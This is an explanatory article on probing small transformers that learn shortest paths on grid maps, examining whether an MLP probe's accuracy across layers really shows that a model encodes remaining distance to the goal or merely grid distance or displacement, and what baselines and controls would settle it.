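# Probing transformers for remaining distance to a goal: what accuracy by layer shows about distance-based heuristics

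## Maps, hidden states and probes

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A small one can learn to write a shortest route across a map from a start to a goal, one move at a time. To study what it computes along the way, researchers train a much smaller model, called a probe, to use the transformer's internal numbers to predict some quantity, such as the number of moves left to the goal. If the probe does well on cases outside its training data, those numbers carry information about that quantity. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict the number of moves left on one map and tested it on another. They took its high accuracy as support for the idea that their transformer had learned a reusable distance-based heuristic, a rule that picks the next move by estimating the distance to the goal.

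Correct paths alone do not show which rule produced them, because following the compass direction of the goal and counting the remaining moves lead to the same moves on many questions. Wrong paths can also mislead. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful street map of Manhattan inside a transformer whose illegal turns had led earlier researchers to conclude that its map was incoherent.

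### Distances on a grid with blocked edges

In this research, a map is a grid of nodes. Edges join each node to its neighbours to the north, south, east and west, and some of those edges are blocked. Tong and colleagues trained their model to write shortest paths on a 50-by-40 map, which has 2,000 nodes. A path is a series of moves along open edges, and it is a shortest path if no other path between the same two nodes takes fewer moves. Two nodes often have several shortest paths between them.

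Take a current node at (0,0) and a goal at (3,0), where the first number is the column and the second the row, and north is up. On an open grid the shortest path is three moves east. Now let a wall block the edges between columns 1 and 2 in rows -1, 0 and 1:

```
row  2    o---o---o---o
          |   |   |   |
row  1    o---o   o---o
          |   |   |   |
row  0    S---o   o---G
          |   |   |   |
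row -1    o---o   o---o
          |   |   |   |
row -2    o---o---o---o

column    0   1   2   3
```

The only way from S to G is now around the wall, through row 2 or row -2. That takes two moves out, three across and two back, for a total of seven. The wall changes only two of the four quantities that describe the situation.

| Quantity | Definition | Open grid | With the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
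| Displacement | signed horizontal and vertical offset from the current node to the goal | (+3, 0) | (+3, 0) |
| Grid distance | horizontal plus vertical separation, ignoring blocked edges (also called Manhattan distance) | 3 | 3 |
| Remaining distance | number of moves on a shortest path to the goal, given the blocked edges | 3 | 7 |
| Detour | remaining distance minus grid distance | 0 | 4 |

The detour on such a grid is always an even number of moves. Each move changes one coordinate by one, so it raises or lowers the grid distance by one. A path has to bring that distance to zero, so every move that raises it requires another to cancel it, and each such pair adds two moves to the detour. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) note in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that two nodes side by side on the grid are always an odd number of moves apart, whatever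 walls stand between them, which follows from the same fact.

Along one of the northern routes, N N E E E S S, the remaining distance is 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and the grid distance is 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The grid distance rises until the route reaches row 2, and the two distances are equal from there on. They differ at only two of the eight nodes, even though the route starts with a large detour.

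### From a path to hidden states

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Tong and colleagues write a path as a start marker, the name of the start node, the name of the goal, a colon, then the start node again, the moves, the goal and an end marker. If the start node has the name a and the goal the name b, the northern route becomes (leaving out the two markers)

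a b : a N N E E E S S b

Everything up to the colon is the question, and the rest is the answer. The question contains no coordinates or information about walls. After the start node, the answer contains only compass letters. Tong and colleagues chose this format so that the model could not rely on memorised sequences of node names. Partway through a path, the current node is therefore not written down, but it can be worked out from the start node, the moves so far and the map. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' models instead write a path as the list of nodes it visits, one token per node, so the current node is always the latest token.

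The models in these studies are decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT family. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, eight of them in the model of Tong and colleagues. The vector a transformer holds for one token after a given layer is the hidden state of that token at that layer. Hidden states are long: the Manhattan model has 1,600 numbers per token at each of its 48 layers. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it. In the form given in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at one token is

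hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention term + feed-forward term

The attention term brings in information from elsewhere in the sequence. For each token, the layer computes weights over that token and the ones before it, and uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors derived from their hidden states. The feed-forward term then transforms the result at each token separately. Because every layer does both, the next layer can use information that attention has copied to a token in its further computation.

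A mask sets the attention weight on all later tokens to zero, so the hidden state at the second N in the example can contain information about a, b, the colon and the first N, but none about the five moves that follow. This holds even when a researcher feeds the complete path through the network at once. A probe at that position therefore can't count the remaining moves in the text. If it predicts a remaining distance of 5, the prediction must be based on the question, the moves already made and whatever the network has stored about the map.

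The network uses the last layer's hidden state at a token to compute a probability for every item in the vocabulary as the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, to raise the probability of the token that does come next. When Tong and colleagues train on shortest paths, only the answer counts towards this adjustment. The training text contains compass letters and node names but never a number of moves, so if the hidden states record the remaining distance, the network has learned to compute it without having it as a target.

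### Maps in the weights and maps in the prompt

To find a way around the wall, a model needs to know where the wall is. In one group of experiments, this information is in the weights. Tong and colleagues first train their model on 10 million random walks over all their maps, about 1.3 billion tokens. At the end of that stage, the paths it writes always keep to open edges but are never the shortest ones. They then train it on shortest paths on one of the maps. The Manhattan model of Beckmann and colleagues also learned its map, a network of 4,516 intersections, from random walks, each written as an origin, a destination and a string of turns. In both cases the question contains only two places, so the model has to rely on the map stored in its weights.

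Other researchers write the map into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Ivanitskiy and colleagues present each maze as a list of connected pairs of nodes in random order, followed by the origin and the target. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, a text drawing of the grid with one token per cell, and asked for one move at a time. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, presented the map less directly, as a walk through a 4 by 4 grid written as alternating node names and compass directions. The model has to work out the layout from the walk. They drew new node names for every sequence, so memorizing particular names doesn't help.

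Whether a model is given a graph in its prompt or memorises it in its weights can decide whether it learns to find paths at all. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph in which many paths of equal length branch out from one root, and the model must write the path from the root to a given end. In the original version of this task, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph, and models trained on next-token prediction fail even when the graph is small. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had the model memorise the edges of one fixed graph, and it then found paths to ends it had never practised, on very large graphs. They attribute this success to how the weights store the graph, with the vectors for the nodes coming to reflect how many steps apart the nodes are, even for nodes that never occur together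 in training. A finding about distance in a model that has memorised its graph therefore gives limited grounds for expecting the same in a model that reads the graph from its prompt, and vice versa.

Whether the map is in the prompt or in the weights also affects what counts as a new map. A model that reads the map from its prompt can be given an unfamiliar layout with every question, but a model that relies on a map stored in its weights must have learned that map's edges in training. When Tong and colleagues test on a new map, the model has already learned the map's edges from random walks but has not yet been asked for shortest paths on it.

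### Training and scoring a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general procedure for finding a property of a trained model's inputs in its hidden states. To probe for remaining distance, the researcher runs many paths through the transformer and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. An ordinary search algorithm uses the known map to compute the true remaining distance for each case. The researcher then trains a probe to predict this distance from the hidden state. The transformer is frozen, meaning its weights do not change, so the probe can use only information that is already in the hidden state. Repeating this with a new probe at every layer gives a layer profile, the list of accuracies from the first layer to the last.

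Some probes sort distances into classes, such as "5 or 6 moves", and are scored on accuracy, the share of cases they put in the right class. Others output a number and are scored on their average error in moves. Neither score means much without a comparison. Always guessing the most common class gets some cases right. Belinkov reports that probes on randomised versions of a network also recover a significant amount of information, so the trained network's score should be compared with theirs too.

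Probes differ in how much computation they can do themselves. Write h for the hidden state and ŷ for the prediction. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the components of h and adds a constant:

ŷ = Wh + b

An MLP probe (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) has a hidden layer in between:

ŷ = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

ReLU is a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Adding it lets a probe compute quantities that a linear probe can't. Suppose that one component of the hidden state is the horizontal part of the displacement, x, which is +3 when the goal lies three columns east and −3 when it lies three columns west. The horizontal separation is 3 in both cases. A linear probe on this component computes wx + b, which equals 3 at both values only if w is 0 and b is 3, and then it outputs 3 for every goal on the map. An MLP probe with two hidden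 units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the separation for every x, even though the separation itself isn't in the hidden state.

A linear probe measures what a simple readout can recover, while an MLP probe measures whether the information is present "in some form", as *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) puts it. Their accuracy can differ widely. Arghal and colleagues trained both kinds to tell from GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states whether each cell of the grid contained a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. On 11 by 11 grids, the MLP probe was right 75.7% of the time and the linear probe 39.1%. They infer that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But a gap that large also means the MLP probe is doing much of the computation, so a high MLP score doesn't show whether the probe read the quantity directly or computed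 it from others.

A probe can also score well by memorising labels. Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised, in which the probe is given random labels. The hidden states can't help it predict these, so it can only do well by memorising them. Linear probes tend to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones. The difference tends to be small for nonlinear probes, which suggests that some of their accuracy on real labels also comes from memorising.

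A probe can memorise its training examples, so it must be scored on different ones. How different they must be depends on what the probe could have memorised. Holding back some of the questions from a map rules out memory of whole questions, but the held-back questions still involve the same nodes. A probe that had learned to recognise the hidden states of particular nodes, and roughly how far apart those nodes lie, could answer many of them without any general measure of distance. The stricter test uses a disjoint map, one that shares no nodes with the map used for shortest-path training and for training the probe. Distances memorised between nodes on the first map therefore don't apply to the second.

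## A probe trained on one map and tested on another

The probing experiment takes up one paragraph and one table in the appendix of a paper that Tong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their main question was when a language model can apply what it has learned to problems unlike those it was trained on. One test was spatial transfer, in which the model has to solve shortest-path questions on a map that was not used in its shortest-path training. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, a conference abstract about the same kind of experiment, compares this to a person who learns to walk shortest paths in New York and can then do so in Paris, given a map. The other test was length scaling, in which the shortest paths are longer than any in training. The model did well at spatial transfer and much worse at length scaling, and Tong and colleagues used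 the probe to help explain its success at spatial transfer.

### Two stages of training

The transformer has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel. It follows the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, but Tong and colleagues trained it from scratch, so all its information about maps comes from their data.

The first-stage random walks cover all the maps and average about 130 tokens. Tong and colleagues made even the shortest walk much longer than any second-stage path, so that the model would learn which nodes are neighbours but not how to find short routes. When they checked this with shortest-path questions, the true shortest path was on average about 7% as long as the route the model wrote.

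In the second stage, the model learned to write shortest paths of up to 20 moves on a single map. After this training, 97.26% of the paths it wrote were shortest paths. In a test, the model receives only the question, which ends with the colon, and writes the rest.

### Ten classes of path length

Tong and colleagues trained a separate MLP probe on the hidden states of each layer. Write x for the hidden state of the chosen token at one layer. The probe computes

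p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The matrix W₂ acts first and W₁ second, producing one score for each of ten classes. Softmax then turns the scores s₁ to s₁₀ into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + ... + exp(s₁₀))

The classes cover path lengths from 1 to 20 moves, with two lengths in each: 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 19–20. The probe learned from paths on the map of the second training stage, and Tong and colleagues tested it on paths from a disjoint map. These are its accuracies:

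| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 35.94 | 32.78 | 57.85 | 76.58 | 83.14 | 86.29 | 85.77 | 81.55 |

Accuracy rises steeply from layer 1, peaks at layer 5 and drops somewhat at layer 7. Even at the peak, the probe puts about one path in seven in the wrong class. The figures don't show how far off those answers are. If a path has 13 moves, predicting 11–12 counts as the same error as predicting 1–2.

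Tong and colleagues also looked for a linear probe, which they say would support a stronger conclusion, but "we have not yet identified one that performs well in this setting". The ten classes are not what stands in its way. Suppose that some weighted sum of the hidden state's components equalled the remaining distance, d. A linear probe could then compute u = (d + 0.5)/2 and give class c the score

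c·u − c²/2

This score is highest for the class whose number is closest to u. For d = 7, u is 3.75, and classes 3, 4 and 5 score 6.75, 7 and 6.25. The probe correctly picks class 4, which covers 7 and 8 moves.

The lack of a good linear probe is therefore evidence against the simplest possibility, that the model stores the distance as a single quantity represented in the same way on both maps. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because Tong and colleagues give no scores for the linear probes they tried and do not say whether these did badly on both maps or only on the new one.

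### What a fixed token position can test

Tong and colleagues read the hidden state at the same token position in every path, so the probe cannot infer the remaining distance from the number of tokens so far. No path in the shortest-path training has more than 20 moves, so a token that comes after 18 moves has at most two moves left. A probe given hidden states from all along such paths could learn to recognise late positions and assign them to the lowest class, without any information about the map or the goal. With a fixed position, it has to rely on something else in the hidden state, such as information about the two nodes and the map.

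Tong and colleagues do not say which token they used, and their description is hard to reconcile with any single position. They write that the hidden state there already includes information from "the traversed path", which suggests that the model had made some moves. But in a one-move path, the name of the goal comes straight after that move. If they counted positions from the start of the sequence and included one-move paths, the token can be no later than the first move, because at any later position those paths would already have ended and the probe could recognise them by their endings.

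The token may come later, with the classes counting the moves still to come. In that case, the longest paths in the probe's data must have had more than 20 moves, beyond the limit of the shortest-path training. Or the token may be the colon or the start node that follows it. The model has not yet made a move at that point, and the probe predicts the length of the whole path from the question alone.

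The appendix has the heading "Model tracks distance to the end node". A model that tracks distance would keep an estimate that falls by one with each move along a shortest path. A single hidden state per path cannot show this. To test for tracking on the walled map in the previous section, a researcher would read the hidden state before each move of the route N N E E E S S and check whether the estimates of remaining distance run 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

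Such a test should also include wrong moves. Stepping back south after the first move raises the remaining distance from 6 to 7. A model that computed the path length once at the start and then counted down would represent the distance as 5 after the same two moves. Tong and colleagues' probe is too coarse for this kind of test. Along the northern route the correct classes are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, so half of the changes in distance would leave the correct class the same.

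Beckmann and colleagues tracked a different quantity, the taxi's position, through a model's rides. They could decode the current intersection with 99% accuracy, even on rides between distant places. Erasing past positions from the hidden states made the current position harder to decode, but erasing past moves did not. This is evidence that the model updates a running estimate of the taxi's position.

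### Details missing from the paper

Tong and colleagues give neither the share of test paths in each class nor the score of any baseline. Guessing would be right 10% of the time if the ten classes were equally common, but they probably were not. In the shortest-path training data, the mean length was about 13.25 moves and the standard deviation about 4.85. These figures are close to the mean of 13.67 and standard deviation of 4.82 that would result if the frequency of each length from 1 to 20 were proportional to the length. On an open grid, the number of nodes at a given distance does grow in proportion to that distance. The top class, 19–20, would then contain 39 of every 210 paths, and always choosing it would give an accuracy of 18.6%. If the probe's test paths had a similar mix of lengths, the accuracies at layers 3 to 7 are far above this. A more informative comparison than a constant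 guess would be a model that has learned the maps but has not been trained on shortest paths. Tong and colleagues had such a model from the end of the first training stage, but they report no probe results for it.

It is also unclear what "layer 0" refers to. Tong and colleagues built their model with Hugging Face's Transformers software. According to the *Transformers documentation*, this software returns hidden states from the embedding, the step that turns each token into its first vector, and from every layer. An eight-layer model would therefore have nine entries, but the table has eight. Either layer 0 is the embedding and the table omits the last layer's output, or layer 0 is the first layer's output.

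This model adds information about a token's position through attention, so the embedding depends only on which token it is. If Tong and colleagues probed the colon and layer 0 is the embedding, the probe received the same vector for every path and had to predict the same class. Its accuracy at layer 0 could then be 35.94% only if one class contained that share of the test paths, nearly twice the share estimated above. It is therefore more likely that layer 0 is the output of the first layer, or that the probed token differs between paths.

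The paper includes no repeated runs or error bars for the probe and doesn't give the number of test paths. With 1,000 test paths, an accuracy of 86% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, twice the difference between layers 5 and 6. The paper also omits the width of the probe's hidden layer, which affects how much computation the probe itself can do.

It is also unclear which model and test map the accuracies belong to. Tong and colleagues trained many versions of the model on different selections of shortest paths, and used three disjoint maps that differ in size and in how many edges are blocked. The choice of map could matter a great deal, because the remaining distance nearly always equals the grid distance on a map with few blocked edges.

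Other researchers could fill many of these gaps, because Tong and colleagues have released their code, maps, path data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The checkpoints come from the end of the random-walk stage, from their best model after shortest-path training, and from a model trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct shortest path. The listed scripts cover training, evaluation and several of the paper's figures but not the probe, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to write that code and choose which token to probe. The accuracies might not match exactly, because the released data are for 50-by-50 maps, while the paper describes the main training map as 50 by 40. A new probe on the random-walk checkpoint would still provide the missing comparison.

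### From probe accuracy to a reusable heuristic

In the main text, Tong and colleagues turn to the probe to explain spatial transfer. They compare their model to a language model that has learned a rule in English and can apply it in the other languages it knows. In their view, this kind of success suggests that the model contains general procedures that work on any map, and does not merely remember sequences of nodes. The example they give is the heuristic "move to an adjacent node towards the end node", and they refer to the appendix for evidence. Step by step, the argument is as follows:

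1. The probe's accuracy shows that the hidden states carry the remaining distance.
2. The probe learned from one map and also works on a disjoint one, so the model encodes this distance in a way that is common to both maps.
3. A model that has the remaining distance can apply the heuristic "move towards the goal".
4. This heuristic works on any map whose edges the model knows, so it helps explain spatial transfer.

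Tong and colleagues word their conclusion cautiously. They say that knowing the distance "would allow" the model to apply such heuristics, and they describe the accuracies as "supporting the hypothesis that the model encodes distance-based heuristics as reusable operators". In the main text they go a little further, describing the heuristic as something "which we probed". The probe predicted a path length, but a heuristic connects distances to moves, and the experiment did not examine how the model chooses its moves.

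The accuracy table is directly relevant to the first two steps. For the second, it would help to know the probe's accuracy on new paths from its own training map, which Tong and colleagues do not report. If that accuracy were 87%, the probe would lose almost nothing on the disjoint map, and the case for a common code would be strong. If it were 99%, a good part of what the probe had learned would apply only to the first map.

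The third step assumes that the model can use a distance to choose a move, and the fourth assumes that it does so when it solves questions on new maps. Tong and colleagues could have tested the fourth indirectly, because their models solved anywhere from 8% to more than 90% of the questions on new maps, depending on which shortest paths they were trained on. If a shared code for distance makes spatial transfer possible, the probe should do much better on the models that transfer well than on those that do not. Tong and colleagues report only one set of probe accuracies, so this comparison has yet to be made.

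## Whether the probe reads path distance or works out a substitute

Tong and colleagues first argue that the hidden states carry the remaining distance, based on the probe's accuracy, which reaches 86.29% at the best layer. But a probe can be accurate without reading the distance itself, because the remaining distance correlates with several other quantities. Goals that take many moves to reach mostly lie far away on the grid. The whole path to them is also long, as is any route the model may already have chosen.

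At a fixed token position, every path includes the same number of completed moves, so the length of the whole path and the remaining distance differ by a constant. A probe that predicts one therefore also predicts the other. Only a comparison of several positions along a path could distinguish them.

A more serious possibility is that the probe counts the moves in a route the model has already chosen. If the model works out its whole answer before it writes the first move, the hidden state at the colon might hold the moves N N E E E S S in some form. An MLP probe could count them and put the path in the 7–8 class. The probe would be right, but the model would not have used a distance to choose its route. On every question the model answers correctly, the planned route is as long as the remaining distance, so we can't use these questions to tell which of the two the probe reads.

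The model's mistakes can show whether the probe depends on the map or on the planned route. When Tong and colleagues sorted the model's failures on paths of 10 to 20 moves, 80% were routes that reached the goal along open edges but were too long. Like other detours, such a route exceeds the remaining distance by an even number of moves, so its length always falls in a higher class. The probe should predict that higher class if it depends on the planned route, and the lower one if it depends on the map. Tong and colleagues asked 3,000 questions for each range of lengths in their tests of path length, so a 5% failure rate would give about 120 usable cases per range.

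### How a detour shifts the class

Grid distance needs the closest attention because computing it requires no information about walls. It matters how often grid distance would give the right class.

Since each class covers two lengths, the class of a distance is half that distance, rounded up. Write m for the grid distance and 2k for the detour, which is always even. The remaining distance is m + 2k, and its class is

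(m + 2k)/2, rounded up = (m/2, rounded up) + k

Because k is a whole number, rounding leaves it unchanged, so a detour of 2k moves shifts the label by exactly k classes. On the walled map, the grid distance of 3 is in class 2 and the remaining distance of 7 is in class 4, so the 4-move detour shifts the label by two classes.

Whether a detour changes the label depends on how many lengths each class covers. If each covered three, distances of 4 and 6 would share a class, and a detour of 2 moves could go unnoticed. The classes here cover two lengths each, so every detour changes the label, though they are too coarse to follow a countdown move by move.

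A predictor that simply outputs the class of the grid distance is therefore right on every pair of nodes without a detour and wrong on every pair with one. Its accuracy equals the share of detour-free pairs in the test data. Tong and colleagues do not report that share, and until someone does, 86.29% means little. If more than 86% of the test pairs had no detour, a predictor without any information about walls would do as well as the probe's best layer. If the share was smaller, the probe must have got some of the detours right. Call the share s. Even if the probe was right on every detour-free pair, its accuracy on the others was at least (0.8629 − s)/(1 − s):

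| Share of test pairs without a detour | Lowest possible accuracy on pairs with a detour |
|---|---|
| 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 40% | 77% |
| 20% | 83% |

The lower rows would be much better evidence than the first, but they would not be conclusive either, because the displacement partly predicts whether there will be a detour. Suppose a random process blocks a quarter of all edges. A goal ten columns due east has only one route of ten moves, and the chance that all ten of its edges are open is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. A goal five columns east and five rows north is also at grid distance 10, but it has 252 routes of ten moves, of which about 14 are open on average. A probe could learn to add a class or two for goals that lie due east, and so get many detours right without any information about where the walls are.

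The share of detour-free pairs could vary a lot between the paper's maps. The three test maps have 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 nodes. Their "sparsity" is 25% to 75%, but Tong and colleagues don't define the term. It can't be the share of blocked edges, because a connected 50-by-50 map needs at least 2,499 of its 4,900 edges open, which leaves at most 49% blocked.

The share can be estimated from the maps alone, without the transformer. Tong and colleagues released their maps as adjacency matrices, which record which nodes an open edge joins. A breadth-first search, which explores a map outwards from one node a move at a time, finds the remaining distance from that node to every other. Comparing these distances with the grid distances shows which pairs have a detour. Tong and colleagues may have tested the probe on different maps from those they released, so the result would be only an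 estimate, but it would show which row of the table is closest.

### Computing grid distance inside the probe

A probe can output the grid distance even if the hidden state does not contain it. The displacement is enough. Write x for its horizontal part and y for its vertical part, and suppose that one weighted sum of the hidden state's components equals x and another equals y. Two hidden units of an MLP probe can then turn x into |x|, and two more can turn y into |y|:

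|x| + |y| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y)

Four hidden units thus turn a displacement into a grid distance. The matrix that follows can cut this number into ordered classes by giving class c the score

(c/2)(|x| + |y|) + c/4 − c²/2

For the displacement (+3, 0), the four units hold 3, 0, 0 and 0, and classes 1, 2 and 3 score 1.25, 1.5 and 0.75. The probe predicts class 2, which is correct on the open grid but two classes too low on the walled grid.

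The last two terms of the score are constants, but the formula that Tong and colleagues give for their probe has none. Without any constant, this construction fails, because doubling the displacement would double every score and leave the order of the classes unchanged, so near and far goals in the same direction would get the same label. The formula may simply omit constants that the probe does have. Hewitt and Liang (2019) say they left the constants out of an almost identical formula for brevity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Even if the probe has no constants, a fifth hidden unit can supply one if the hidden states have any component that is the same for every path.

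A linear probe can't do this, even when it only has to choose between classes, because the difference between two classes' scores is also a weighted sum plus a constant. If class 4 scores higher than another class for goals seven columns east and seven columns west, it also scores higher for every goal on the line between them. The probe would therefore put a goal one column away, which may take a single move, in class 4, the class for 7 or 8 moves.

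We don't know whether the model stores the displacement in such a form, but doing so would have helped it in training. The long routes it wrote after the random-walk stage were all valid, which elsewhere in the paper means that they also reached the goal. To end a long walk at the right node, a model has to keep track of where it is. It could do this with little computation by adding up the compass moves and stopping when the total matches the displacement from start to goal. But it could also follow the walk from node to node on its stored map, so valid paths alone do not prove that it stores the displacement.

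An experiment on time series shows that an MLP probe can easily compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the model. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* uses PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a series of measurements into short stretches and turns each into a vector. Its probes predict several quantities, including volatility, a measure of how much the values vary. MLP probes reached their full accuracy on quantities like volatility at the embedding, before the first transformer layer, because they computed them from the raw values. Linear probes improved after the feed-forward step, which had put the information into a form they could use.

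### What the failure of linear probes suggests

If the model stores the displacement, that would explain why Tong and colleagues found a good MLP probe but no good linear one, because only the MLP probe can compute an unsigned distance from the displacement.

A model that stores the remaining distance in a nonlinear form would show the same gap between linear and MLP probes as a model that stores only the displacement, which ignores the wall. For example, the hidden state could contain an arrow that points towards the goal, with a length equal to the number of moves left. The arrow is (+3, 0) on the open grid, the same as the displacement, and (+7, 0) on the walled map. A linear probe fails as before, because goals in opposite directions have opposite arrows. The four hidden units from the construction above would add the absolute values of the arrow's components and give 7, the right answer.

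An intermediate possibility is that the hidden state contains vectors for the current node and the goal, like those Noroozizadeh and colleagues found, and that the distance between these vectors reflects how many steps apart the nodes are. No single component would hold the remaining distance, but an MLP probe could compute it from the two vectors. The probe would then do part of the computation, but the information about the walls would still come from the transformer.

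The model's success on walled maps gives the nonlinear reading some support. A detour includes at least one move away from the goal on the grid, and displacement alone doesn't determine where that move belongs. Tong and colleagues' best model finds over 90% of the shortest paths on new maps. If many of these have detours, the model must use information about walls at some point. But this information may be a choice of route rather than a distance, and the model may not yet have it at the token the probe uses.

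*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a very flexible probe can succeed because of its own power, but also notes that linear probes miss some representations, such as those of sentence structure, for which researchers have to use squared distances. Many researchers therefore rely on linear probes and use MLP probes as a check. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), which examines how language models represent directions and angles, nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. On some small networks in *Refit the Probe* (2026), the MLP probe did slightly worse than the linear one (0.525 versus 0.560 in one case). Arghal and colleagues also got similar scores from both kinds of probe for distance to the goal in GPT-OSS-20B. A large gap between linear and MLP probes is therefore not inevitable, and needs an explanation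 when it occurs.

A successful linear probe would have ruled out the possibility that the model stored only signed displacement. Even a linear probe can do some arithmetic, though. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense their own movement but not the obstacles around them. A linear probe could tell from an agent's memory whether its last action had led to a collision, with 98% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Wijmans and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the agents had learned to detect collisions. But if the memory recorded "tried to go forward" and "went forward" separately, the probe could have identified most collisions by subtracting one from the other. A linear probe can't work out grid distance from signed displacement in this way, because no weighted sum gives the right answer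 in all directions. It could still have been reading a stored grid distance rather than path distance.

*Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing the literature on probes, describes a negative result as "weak evidence of absence" that concerns only what a linear probe can recover at the chosen place in the network. The failure of Tong and colleagues' linear probes therefore does not show that the model lacks the remaining distance. The model could still contain the displacement, a nonlinear code for the remaining distance, or a geometric map of the nodes.

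### What baselines and controls would show

At later layers, the probe probably does far better than a constant guess, the most basic baseline, but so would a predictor that uses grid distance. A useful baseline has to use the same information as the rival explanation. For the map experiment, this would be a classifier that receives only the displacement, learns from the training map and predicts path lengths on the disjoint map. It could learn the typical detour for each displacement, so it would be at least as hard to beat as grid distance unless the walls differ greatly between the two maps.

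*Excess Separability* requires a baseline of this kind for a different problem, detecting from hidden states whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. Because seen and unseen questions may also differ in wording, the probe has to do better than the strongest classifier a researcher can build from those surface differences alone.

Another common comparison is with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual statistical analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Probes can produce similar findings. In one experiment, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the hidden states of BERT, a language model, and from those of 100 copies with random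 weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

The p-value for this comparison is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random networks and k is the number of those whose probes score at least as well as the trained network's. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

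For the map experiment, an untrained network would be too weak a baseline, because any model that had learned where the nodes lie would beat it. The untrained network has no map, and its vectors for node names are random. Nothing the probe learned from them on one map would help it on another, so it should do little better than a constant guess. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partially trained models as a comparison, and Tong and colleagues' random-walk checkpoint is one. If the probe did equally well on that checkpoint, the most likely explanation would be that it works from positions on the map. A much lower score on the checkpoint would show that shortest-path training had changed the hidden states in a way that helps the probe. The training might have added the remaining distance, or it might only have made the displacement easier to use.

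### Why random labels are the wrong control here

The best-known check on a probe's own abilities is the test with random labels that Hewitt and Liang introduced as a "control task". They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could memorise it. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity:

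| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real labels. But the large MLP probe does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the number of hidden units helped, but dropout, a popular way to limit a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably do so.

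A similar control for the map experiment would give each goal node a random class. This would show how much the probe can memorise, but only on the training map. Hewitt and Liang point out that no probe can score higher on a control task than the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. A disjoint map has no nodes in common with the training map, so control accuracy would stay at chance and selectivity would look high even for a probe that computes grid distance from displacement.

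A probe that computes |x| + |y| can have high selectivity, because random labels detect memorising and this rule works just as well for nodes it was not trained on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that conclusion would be wrong for such a probe.

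*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count the letters in a word, leaves out control tasks for a related reason. No word in its test set occurs in its training set, so the probe can't succeed by memorising words. Its argument also relies on the probe being a single linear layer, which has little capacity of its own. Tong and colleagues meet the first condition with their disjoint map, but not the second, because their probe is an MLP. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to probes that output a number. It draws the random targets for training and test items separately, so there too a probe can't use what it memorised in training to predict the test targets.

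Random labels can still expose other faults when the test items are new. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested MLP probes only on inputs absent from their training, and its control task caught six cases in which a probe had exploited a shortcut in the labels. Uneven class frequencies are one such shortcut, and they probably exist in the map data. Control scores can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the paper pointed the other way. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the representation may make them easier to learn.

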